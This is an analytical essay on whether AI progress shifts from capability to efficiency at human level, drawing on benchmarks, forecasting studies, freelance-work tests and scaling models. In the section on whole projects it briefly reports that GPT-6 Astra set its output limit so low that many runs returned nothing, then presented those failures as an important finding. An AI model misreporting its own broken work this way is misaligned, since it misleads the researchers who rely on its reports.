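# Whether AI progress shifts from capability to efficiency once systems reach human level on most tasks

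## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

An AI system can improve on earlier ones in capability or efficiency. A capability gain means it does a task that no earlier system could do, or does one better than any earlier system. An efficiency gain means it reaches the same result with less money, computation or time. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have improved in both ways since about 2020. Some researchers and forecasters expect progress to shift mainly to price and speed once AI systems do most tasks about as well as people. Others reply that machines can keep improving at a task long after they pass human performance, which is just the level people happen to reach.

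Developers use computation on a model at two stages, training and inference. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large set of examples or earn high scores. Inference is running the finished model to do work, and it takes computation for every request. Efficiency gains can reduce the computation needed at either stage. More efficient training lets more developers build a model of a given ability, while more efficient inference lets the same computers do more work. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

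### The argument and its three versions

As a chain of premises, the claim runs like this:

1. AI systems are close to human-level performance on most tasks.
2. Gains above that level are impossible, hard to obtain, or not worth paying for.
3. So further progress will appear mainly as lower cost and higher speed.

No single author makes the whole argument. The writers who come closest each make part of it, and some of them reject the rest. Premise 2 also combines three claims that need different evidence: that gains beyond the human level are impossible, that they are hard to obtain, and that they are not worth paying for. The first depends on how far the best human result on a task is from the best possible result, the second on training methods, and the third on buyers and prices. Any of the three would be enough to keep capability near the human level, but some would be firmer limits than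 others. No amount of spending would produce an impossible gain, while a new method might be enough to produce a difficult one, and a lower price might be enough to make an unprofitable one worthwhile.

The case for "impossible" rests on tasks where skilled people may already do about as well as can be done. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to "blow past human performance" on relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. Chess is one, because playing well depends on calculation, which people do slowly. In many other areas, they think most of the remaining error is irreducible, meaning that it comes from chance in the events themselves and no amount of skill removes it. In slides on the same work, Narayanan sorts the limits on human ability into computational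 ones (chess), intrinsic ones (writing) and limits of knowledge (medical research). Limits of knowledge fit poorly with the other two, since the right experiment can shift them.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept only part of the claim, since they think AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They compare AI with people who use AI themselves, so the human baseline rises as the tools improve. But they offered two test cases, predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

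Forecasting has since become a good example of the evidence on this version of the claim. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate prediction. In July 2026 the institute found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. But even a perfect measurement of parity would not show whether a system will stop at the human level or pass it. That would require an estimate of the limit on forecasting accuracy that does not depend on how well people do.

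The blogger Scott Alexander attempted one in August 2026, in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. Alexander used a scale on which the average person scores about 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100, and then borrowed the size of possible gains from elsewhere:

- If AI's final lead over the best people equals the lead that prediction markets had over simple statistical models in a 2010 study, AI tops out at 56.
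- If it equals the lead of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters, the figure is 65.
- If it resembles the lead of chess engines over human champions, the figure is 85.

These are rough analogies, as Alexander more or less admits, but they turn a yes-or-no dispute into one about size. If a prediction market full of strong human forecasters gave a 50% chance to something that then happened, the three imagined systems would on average have given it 54%, 56% and 62%. Alexander puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters, yet a sceptic could conclude from the three systems' percentages that there is very little room to improve. Improvement is almost certainly not impossible in the strict sense, since even the best forecaster has bad days, but the claim that there is not much left to gain is harder to dismiss.

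In one version of the claim, capability gains beyond human level are possible but hard to obtain. This could happen because language models learn first from what people have written. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, reports that David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading AI researchers, hold that the knowledge to be had from human data in mathematics, coding and science "is rapidly approaching a limit". Taken alone, that limit would make human level a likely place for progress to stall. But Silver and Sutton want systems to learn from their own experience, which they present as the path to superhuman intelligence.

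In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) described a more general stall as one of two futures that would not be surprising. In the first, language models do most or all economically useful cognitive tasks better than human experts within three to five years. In the second, the stall, the best models in five years are better only in "normal" ways. They cost considerably less and are somewhat more capable, but they don't upend the world order. Carlini said neither extreme was likely and expected something in between. Carlini suggested that progress might plateau because training data, computing power or funding runs out, or because the transformer, the network design behind language models, has a hard limit.

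None of those causes depends on AI reaching human level. Money can run out when models are worse than people or when they are far better. So Carlini's second future reaches the same conclusion as the argument, that models get cheaper with only ordinary gains in capability, but for a different reason. Carlini also acknowledges that little supports a stall at any particular point. Physics explains why a hot-air balloon cannot reach the moon, but Carlini knew of no comparable law for language models, only a series of limits that critics had proposed and models had then exceeded. The best evidence for a slowdown in March 2025 was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that scored only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every test, but that evidence looks weaker now.

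In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2022) expected AI systems to become "wildly superhuman" eventually and wrote that "there probably won't be strong technological hurdles right around human level". He listed this among his points of agreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic. Christiano's brief argument is that if the existing rate of progress continues, not much time will pass between weak systems and very strong ones.

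This argument extrapolates from a trend that may not continue. Still, anyone who expects a hurdle exactly at human level should be able to explain what would cause it, and human training data is the only candidate so far that could put one there. Christiano's wording covers only a "technological" hurdle, so a shortage of customers could still slow progress. Later in the same post, Christiano treats it as unclear whether AI systems will understand much that people do not, or will understand less and compensate with advantages such as speed. The post is therefore compatible with a period in which machines are ahead mainly on speed, as long as that period is temporary.

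In *When will language models be good enough?*, machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) asks whether language models will follow the same path as airliners. Airliners had been getting faster for years before the Boeing 747, and Boeing's main project at the time was a supersonic one. Some sixty years later, airliners still look like the 747, because halving the length of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the extra cost and noise. Raffel cites two estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field: training costs grow about fivefold each year, while the computation needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. If both rates held for two years, a new frontier model would cost 25 times as much to train, and today's performance would need an eighth of the computation.

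The more expensive product may not be worth its price. Raffel retells a story in which the programmer Simon Willison asked Fable, a frontier model, to fix a simple fault in a user interface. The model built a framework for running the program and taking screenshots, and then changed two lines. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done better. Someone who wants a taco recipe also doesn't need a model that can settle conjectures left open by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Raffel therefore suggests that the "most prudent path" may be to shrink models that are already good enough.

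This is the most practical version of the argument, but it is narrower than it looks. It is partly advice to developers, who may ignore it. Its threshold is "good enough", which may differ from human level. A recipe can be good enough while falling well short of the best cooks' standard, but a proof of an open conjecture is useful only if it succeeds where every mathematician has failed. Raffel limits the point to areas where models are already quite helpful, and grants that superhuman performance on most computer-based tasks could be possible. Even if it is possible, it may not become widespread, just as most air travel stayed subsonic after supersonic flight became possible.

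### What "human-level" leaves unsaid

Human-level performance means doing a task about as well as people do it, but the phrase is indefinite until somebody specifies the task and whether the people are average, expert or the best alive. Carlini proposed dropping the phrase altogether, arguing that nobody can measure it on a single axis. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) collects well-known definitions of artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI with human breadth. One sets the standard at "a well-educated adult". Another, from OpenAI, requires systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". These standards are far apart, since a well-educated adult cannot do most of the jobs in a hospital. Superhuman performance is easier to define, as doing a task better than the best people can,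 whatever the cost.

Goldfeder and colleagues go further and object to using human performance as the standard. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, is good at chess compared with other people but poor compared with an ordinary computer program. If that holds for other tasks, human level measures what people can do and doesn't indicate the best performance possible.

"Human level" is also ambiguous about cost. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, distinguishes a machine that can do what a person does at any price from one that can do it at a person's price. OpenAI's o3 shows how large the difference can be. In December 2024 it scored 87.5% on a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people, a result that ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) described as arguably approaching human level. But o3 sampled 1,024 attempts at each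 puzzle and cost about $4,560 per puzzle at later list prices, compared with roughly $5 for a person.

Whether the argument holds depends on whether "human level" includes a limit on price. If it doesn't, o3 was already near human level on those puzzles, and getting the same score for $5 would be a later efficiency gain, just as the argument predicts. If it does, the same fall in cost is part of reaching human level, and the period the argument describes has not begun. The definition that AI Impacts quotes from its surveys of AI researchers includes price, because it requires machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Using that definition as the starting point therefore assumes large efficiency gains before premise 1 comes true.

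A third problem is uneven skills. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015), Katja Grace pointed out that if an AI's skills develop at different rates, the others will be far past human level by the time the slowest reaches it. Her example is arithmetic. An AI that is at least as good as people at everything would therefore be extremely superhuman by ordinary standards. So premise 1 has to describe an AI that is well ahead of people at some skills and behind at others, rather than one that equals them at everything.

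### What "most tasks" leaves open

The spread matters because premise 1 covers only most tasks. Suppose AI systems match experts on 80 tasks out of 100. Capability can still grow on the other 20, where systems remain below expert level, and on the 80, if systems start to beat experts. Premise 2 applies only to the 80, so even if it were entirely true, years of capability gains could remain on the other 20.

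How much AI still can't do depends on how one counts tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), an economic model of AI research, weights each task by the hours of labour it takes. If a worker has nine ten-minute tasks and one forty-hour task, a system that can do only the short ones handles 90% of the tasks but less than 4% of the hours.

Task length is also the basis of a common measure of progress, the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model finishes. The time horizon doesn't measure whether a model does a task better than a person would, so it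 can rise for years without showing whether models surpass people on the tasks they already do.

Researchers disagree about whether better work on a task that AI can already do counts as capability or efficiency. Tadepalli reports that Eth and Davidson, in an earlier analysis of whether AI could speed up its own development, count both new tasks and better work on old ones as capability. Tadepalli counts better work on old tasks as efficiency, because in Tadepalli's model one excellent result and several cheap, adequate ones are interchangeable. That simplification is reasonable for estimating how much research a stock of computers can supply, but using it to test whether progress shifts from capability to efficiency would make the shift true by definition. For example, a system that went from writing code as well as an expert to writing it better than anyone alive, at the same cost, would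 count as more efficient.

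## How close are AI systems to human performance on most tasks?

AI systems look closest to human level on tests that least resemble real work. Frontier models outperformed typical experts on exam-style questions in 2025. On short written tasks from ordinary occupations, they usually produce work a manager could use. On whole freelance projects, the best model still falls short of a professional more than half the time, although it does far better than any model did a year ago. Premise 1, that AI systems are close to human-level performance on most tasks, therefore holds for exams, is arguable for short written work and does not yet hold for projects.

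### Exam-style tests

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, has placed AI models on a scale of human expertise. It adapted a method from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that uses scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is. The method puts all models and tests on one scale, so two models can be compared even if they have no tests in common. The lab then added groups of people to the scale, treating each group as a model and using scores from earlier studies.

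Average people scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, experts in the relevant field 2.54 and top performers 4.53. The lab estimates that frontier models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81. If the trend continues, models will match top performers around October 2027.

On these figures, experts score about two points above average people, and top performers score about two points above experts. A model that has just caught up with typical experts would therefore still be about two points below the best people. The figures are uncertain because most of the human groups have only two to four scores. One of the scores for top performers comes from a single person, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who got 90% on a mathematics test.

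GPT-5 is also well behind the current frontier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November 2026 on a closely related index kept by Epoch AI, scoring above the earlier trend. AI systems have also proved conjectures that no mathematician had been able to prove, so in at least one field they are already past the top of the lab's scale.

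The larger problem, which the lab warns about, is that the tests are closed-ended, while real work involves ambiguity, social context and long stretches of revision. One reader objected that the claims can't be true in any ordinary sense, because average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The lab answered that real experts had taken these tests, under time limits, and had done worse than the leading models. Both points are fair, because the models do answer the questions better than experts, but answering such questions is a small part of what employers pay experts for.

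The lab also had to leave out 8 of its 38 benchmarks, because what people find hard on them differs too much from what AI finds hard. When it put them back, average people ranked above experts. This happened because the method counts a test as difficult if AI models do badly on it. Most of the average people's scores came from common-sense tests that AI had struggled with, while the experts had mainly taken science exams. More data would probably fix part of this problem, but the result also supports Carlini's objection that nobody can measure human level on a single axis.

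### Written tasks from ordinary jobs

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of work. The study used 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, with up to two concrete examples of each task. Each example was given to five of the study's 41 language models. People with experience of the job then rated each answer from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would judge it. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better.

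| Standard | Answers that met it | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60% | 88–97% |
| Average worker's quality | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker | 27% | 78–91% |

More than half of the answers that were good enough to use were no better than an average worker's. The top rating requires only that an answer be better than an average worker's, which is far short of superhuman performance. The scale therefore can't show how far above average an answer is, or whether it is better than the best worker's.

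The percentages in the middle column cover all 41 models, including small and old ones. Frontier models did better. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, their rate of sufficient answers rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The projections extend that trend, and Mertens and colleagues treat them as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. Even if the trend continues, they expect near-perfect success at an average worker's standard only by about 2035.

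It is hard to say whether a success rate of 60 or 70% satisfies premise 1. Nobody would say that an accountant can do tax returns if three in ten have to be redone. When Mertens and colleagues required an 80% chance of a sufficient answer, the longest tasks that frontier models could handle took a person about five minutes. But workers' first drafts often need edits too, and the study has no human pass rate to compare with the models' 60%.

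The tasks were also easier than the same work would be in an office. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. They didn't have to open files, use software or ask a colleague questions. In *How will AI automation hit*, an article for MIT's business school, Murray quotes Mertens as warning that the success rates don't mean the same share of tasks can or should be automated today.

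### Whole projects

In the autumn of 2025, when frontier models were giving usable answers to most of those written tasks, they failed at nearly all the paid freelance projects they were tested on. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development, video and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief and files, and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents, which are models with tools that let them work through many steps alone, received the same brief and files. Three evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's, and the agent succeeded if a majority thought a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

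This is a harder standard to meet than an average worker's performance. The freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had each done an average of 2,341 hours of paid work on the platform Upwork. Another equally experienced freelancer would presumably do worse than the recruited one on some projects, so an agent could equal freelancers in general and still score below 100%.

Many of the failures were basic. Evaluators found poor quality in about 46% of the agents' submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some failures were as simple as submitting an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Such problems arise partly because agents use software clumsily and don't check their work, which may be why later systems improved so fast.

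By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that gain came from a new set-up, in which agents had up to 24 hours for each project and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Four months later the best score was 41.3%, from Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The best model still falls short on nearly three projects in five, but it is no longer reasonable to describe AI as scoring near zero on this kind of work.

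Any high score on complex work is suspect if an AI model did the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI systems are still weak at using 3D software.

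Even a system that scored very high on the index would still fall somewhat short of human level. Brand and Burnham reviewed the index and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that whole professions can be automated. Freelance projects come with a written brief, whereas employees often have to work out what the brief should be.

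*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work done by Epoch AI's own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results against the standards Epoch applies to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but no piece of work was good enough to accept without revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none met the standard.

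That result slightly understates what the models can do. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once AI can do it, the models will appear to fail at everything until they can do nearly all the tasks.

### Which tasks count

The list of tasks affects the answer at least as much as the models do. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time, which excluded much of the work that AI can't help with. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to clients, working in a team or physical labour, which probably makes the models look better than they are. But they also left out back-end programming, because their evaluators couldn't easily assess it,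 and programming is one of the things AI does best.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing tasks by their share of the economy. Their own test covers fields where they think a stronger model is most valuable, such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity, and omits others, such as government and real estate. They argue that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Their approach makes sense for tracking the frontier, but it can't show whether AI has reached human level on most tasks, because it leaves out a large share of them.

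Whether capability appears to be growing can depend on which tasks are on the list. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but does better on hard, complex or long tasks. On the freelance projects, it succeeded about twice as often. Someone who tested the two models only on recipes and emails might miss this gain and conclude that capability had stopped growing.

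The results also depend on how tasks are weighted. In 2025, Manus completed 2.5% of the freelance projects, but only 1.2% by value ($1,720 of $143,991). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed equal shares of the projects, but Sonnet's were worth about 50% more. Weighting by hours of human work made a large difference in Tadepalli's example of nine short tasks and one long one, but it would probably change the results less here. In the workplace study, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the chance of a sufficient answer by only about 6.6 percentage points, and on the freelance projects success didn't fall with length at all. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, which is true of software but seems to be a poor guide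 to work in general.

How close AI systems are to human performance on most tasks depends most on physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimated that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work are well within their abilities, while nursing and general repairs are not. Robots and language models together can do about 80% of all job tasks, weighted by working time, but robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

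For physical work, as with o3's puzzles, the answer depends on whether reaching human level requires matching human cost as well as human performance. If it does, premise 1 is decades from being true. Robots are already a good part of the way to matching human performance alone, although a robot that works only in a controlled setting still can't do what a person does in an ordinary one.

### The tasks AI cannot yet do

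Even if AI reached human level on most tasks by a fair count, the remaining tasks could still matter more than all the others. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI), argues that most of AI's future economic gains will come from tasks that AI can't yet perform. Forecasters who start from what AI does now therefore tend to expect the same abilities at lower cost and higher quality, and to overlook new ones.

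Erdil's main example is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models could take over about 20% of tasks, measured by wages.
2. Automation would be worth the cost on 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. On these tasks AI saves about 30% of labour costs. Labour is half of the total cost, so the total saving is 15%, equivalent to a productivity gain of 17.6%.
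4. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives a gain of about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure.

Erdil accepts this as an estimate for slightly better language models, but objects to the first step, which limits the tasks to those AI could do at the time of the estimate.

If AI became cheap enough to use on every task in the original 20%, with the other figures unchanged, the gain would rise to about 3.5%. If it could instead do every task but stayed worthwhile on only 23% of them, the gain would be about 4%. These gains are nearly equal, so the calculation alone doesn't show that new tasks matter more than lower costs. The two effects multiply, so both changes together would give a gain of 17.6%. By this calculation, lower costs are worth more when AI can do more tasks, and it would be odd for developers to pursue only one.

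Erdil's better evidence is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. It did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, all of which were central by 2025. Erdil also warned that on tasks where AI scores near zero, a straight line through past results might put success decades or centuries away. No good test of remote work existed when Erdil wrote that in March 2025. The Remote Labor Index appeared seven months later, and its best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year.

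For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil reasons from the human brain instead. By a common estimate, a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over its first thirty years. Frontier developers were already using that much computation to train a model, so Erdil concluded that they lacked a learning method as good as the brain's. The brain is proof that such a method exists for anything people can do, but it doesn't show how much better than people a machine could become. The argument therefore supports further capability gains only on tasks where AI is still behind.

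Those gains could be very valuable even if they looked small in number. At Epoch, the best models met about two-thirds of the requirements, and a person still had to check and fix every piece of work. Meeting the last third would let Epoch hand the whole task to a model.

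## Can efficiency gains be told apart from capability gains?

Efficiency gains are easy to tell apart from capability gains in a finished system, but the research behind them is harder to classify because developers can usually use the same discovery for either. For example, a training method that halves the necessary computation lets a developer build last year's model at half the cost or a better one at the same cost.

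### One improvement, two effects

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use a simple model to study who would be able to build powerful AI as it became cheaper. They write performance as p = f(i), where p is the AI model's performance, i is the money spent on training computation, and f converts investment into performance.

The value of f depends on hardware price performance, which is the number of operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency, which is how much performance a method gets from those operations. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that every nine months better methods halved the computation needed to recognise images at a given accuracy. At those rates, the cost of reaching a given accuracy falls by a factor of about 3.6 each year.

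Performance rises with investment along a curve, f, and better efficiency shifts the whole curve. A given performance then costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training a program to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. In this example, the performance effect is the extra performance that $1,000 could buy in 2021 compared with 2017.

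Steady gains in performance don't always make a model steadily more useful. Language models struggled to write coherent sentences when they were small, but with more computation they became good enough to run chatbots. Before models reach a threshold like this, better efficiency may seem for a while to only lower costs, even though there is plenty left to gain.

Some tasks have a performance ceiling, a level beyond which better performance is impossible or no longer useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. A better method today can hardly improve on that score, so its main benefit is reaching it more cheaply.

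Some ceilings are technical, because a model has already extracted everything relevant from its training data. The research that Pilz and colleagues cite found such a ceiling only in a simplified experiment, and suggested that most applications were far from one. Other ceilings are practical. For example, recognising rarer words won't improve an app that responds to a fixed list of spoken commands. That ceiling is specific to the app, and the same improvement could be valuable in a program that transcribes medical notes. Competition can also remove a practical ceiling, as in financial trading, where a tiny advantage over a rival can be worth a lot of money.

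### A worked example

Suppose a system's score on a task is 10 × log₁₀(dollars × efficiency), where efficiency starts at 1 and triples every year. Each tenfold increase in spending or efficiency adds 10 points. The numbers are invented, but the shape is realistic, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also models capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training computation. In this example, a leader spends $1 billion on training, a follower spends $10 million, and neither changes its budget.

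| | At the start | After three years, no ceiling | After three years, ceiling of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's score | 90 | 104.3 | 95 |
| Follower's score | 70 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| Cost of scoring 90 | $1 billion | $37 million | $37 million |
| Cost of scoring 95 | $3.2 billion | $117 million | $117 million |

After three years, efficiency is 27 times its starting level, which adds 14.3 points at any budget. If the task has no ceiling, the leader reaches scores nobody had reached before, and it can match its original score with 1/27 of the original budget. The follower improves just as much but stays 20 points behind.

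If the task has a ceiling of 95, the leader reaches it after about a year. From then on, the same research only saves the leader money. The follower keeps improving and reaches 95 after a little over five years, but it is only catching up with the leader.

Efficiency triples every year in both cases, so measuring how fast it improves can't show whether capability will keep growing, which depends on where the ceiling is. The example also doesn't include human scores. If the best person scores 80, systems can gain another 15 points after they pass everyone, but if the best person scores 95, the argument that progress shifts to efficiency at human level is right about this task. The dispute is therefore mostly about where the ceilings are and how many of them are close to what people can do.

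Falling costs don't prove that a system has reached a ceiling, either. After three years, the leader could cut its budget to $37 million and keep its score at 90, even if $1 billion would buy a score of 104.3. Raffel suggests that developers shrink models that are already good enough, which amounts to the same choice. Someone who saw only the scores and prices might conclude that the task had a ceiling at 90.

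### Turning cheaper running into better answers

Cheaper inference can also improve performance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent try. If the cost of a try falls by 90%, the old price of one try buys ten, and the chance of getting at least one correct answer rises to 65% with no change to the model. If the cost falls by 98%, the same money buys 50 tries, and the chance rises to 99.5%.

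Generating several answers works only if something can pick out the correct one. A computer can check a formal proof, and software often comes with tests, but a user with ten business plans might not know which is best. A model can also use extra computation to reason for longer or revise its work, but then it has to recognise its own mistakes.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models benefit from a larger budget of tokens, the fragments of text they read and write. The researchers, mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave six frontier models far more tokens than the tests usually allow. The models could also submit new answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was correct.

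| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
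| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains are large, but the FrontierMath gain is less than one and a half extra problems per model, out of only 12. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests. The gains therefore show what a larger budget can achieve if someone recognises the correct answer, which is more than an ordinary user would get.

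The small gains on the two software tests are weak evidence of a limit, because the usual budgets were already large and the new ones were less than twice as big. HealthBench is better evidence, since a budget about 600 times larger added almost nothing, at least when the test was run and scored this way.

Extra computation helps most when a model is fairly good at a task but not yet reliable, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). A model that is too weak mostly repeats its failures, and a strong one has few failures left to fix. The oldest and newest of five models tested on a simulated 32-step cyberattack both stopped benefiting from more computation, apparently for these two different reasons. The oldest seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest had completed most of the steps.

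Cunningham, a researcher at METR, argues in *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) that usually agents either can do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all, so spending more on them soon stops helping. If that is right, cheaper inference will open up few new tasks for agents. OpenAI's o3 was an exception, since it came close to human level on a set of puzzles at about 900 times the human price, but Cunningham claims only that such cases are relatively rare.

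As models improve, extra spending also keeps helping up to larger budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. A fall in the price of inference therefore helps users of better models more, because those models can do more with the extra tokens.

It is also hard to say exactly where a model's performance levels off. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) puts the plateau at the token budget after which the next increase brings no statistically significant gain. For the open model Qwen3-235B, that was 112,000 tokens on search tasks. But that figure depends on how far apart the tested budgets are, and a small improvement can be real without being statistically significant.

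McFadyen and colleagues came close to separating efficiency from capability directly. They examined whether newer models solved more tasks, solved them more reliably, or used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. Newer models solved more tasks on all six tests in this analysis and were more reliable on five, but used fewer tokens on only four. So capability improved more consistently than efficiency, at least for models released between April 2025 and April 2026. However, the comparison leaves out changes in token prices, which could make a newer model much cheaper even if it used just as many tokens.

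Reliability is the hardest of the three to classify. Suppose one model solves a task half the time and another solves it nine times in ten. The second is more capable in the ordinary sense. But if a computer can check the answers, as in programming, four tries with the first model have a 94% chance of success, so the second model's advantage is saving about three tries, which can count as efficiency. If nobody can check the answers, as in legal advice, extra tries don't help, so the same improvement can count as capability.

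### Catching up through diminishing returns

In the worked example, a follower with a fixed budget catches up only if the leader reaches a ceiling. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that diminishing returns can have a similar effect even if the leader keeps improving. A "meek" model is one whose developer or user has a small budget.

They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. Lower is better. They use a formula from earlier research on language models:

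L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here L is the loss and C is the number of operations used in training. The 1.7 is the part of the loss that more computation can't remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Every tenfold increase in computation reduces the rest by 30%. On their assumptions, $1,000 initially buys 10²⁰ operations, which leaves about 0.85 of removable loss. The next tenfold increase removes 0.26 of that, and the one after it removes 0.18.

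Suppose two developers each start by spending $1,000 on training. Better hardware multiplies what each dollar buys by 1.4 a year, and better methods multiply it by another 2.8. One developer keeps spending $1,000, while the other increases its budget about 3.6-fold every year. By this formula, the bigger spender's lead peaks at about 0.20 after three years and four months, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years, even though it is by then spending about $336 million.

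The same calculation looks less encouraging for the small developer if the lead is measured in time. The small developer needs nearly ten years to reach the loss that its rival reached in five, and more than 19 to reach the loss that its rival reached in ten. Its delay grows even as the gap in loss shrinks, which matters to a company that wants an ability as soon as it exists.

People who only want to use a model could catch up much faster. If the cost of running models falls to a tenth, they can run a model ten times larger on the same budget, and by the usual rule that model took about 100 times as much computation to train. Eventually they can run the best model available even on a small budget, but only if someone pays to train it and lets others use it.

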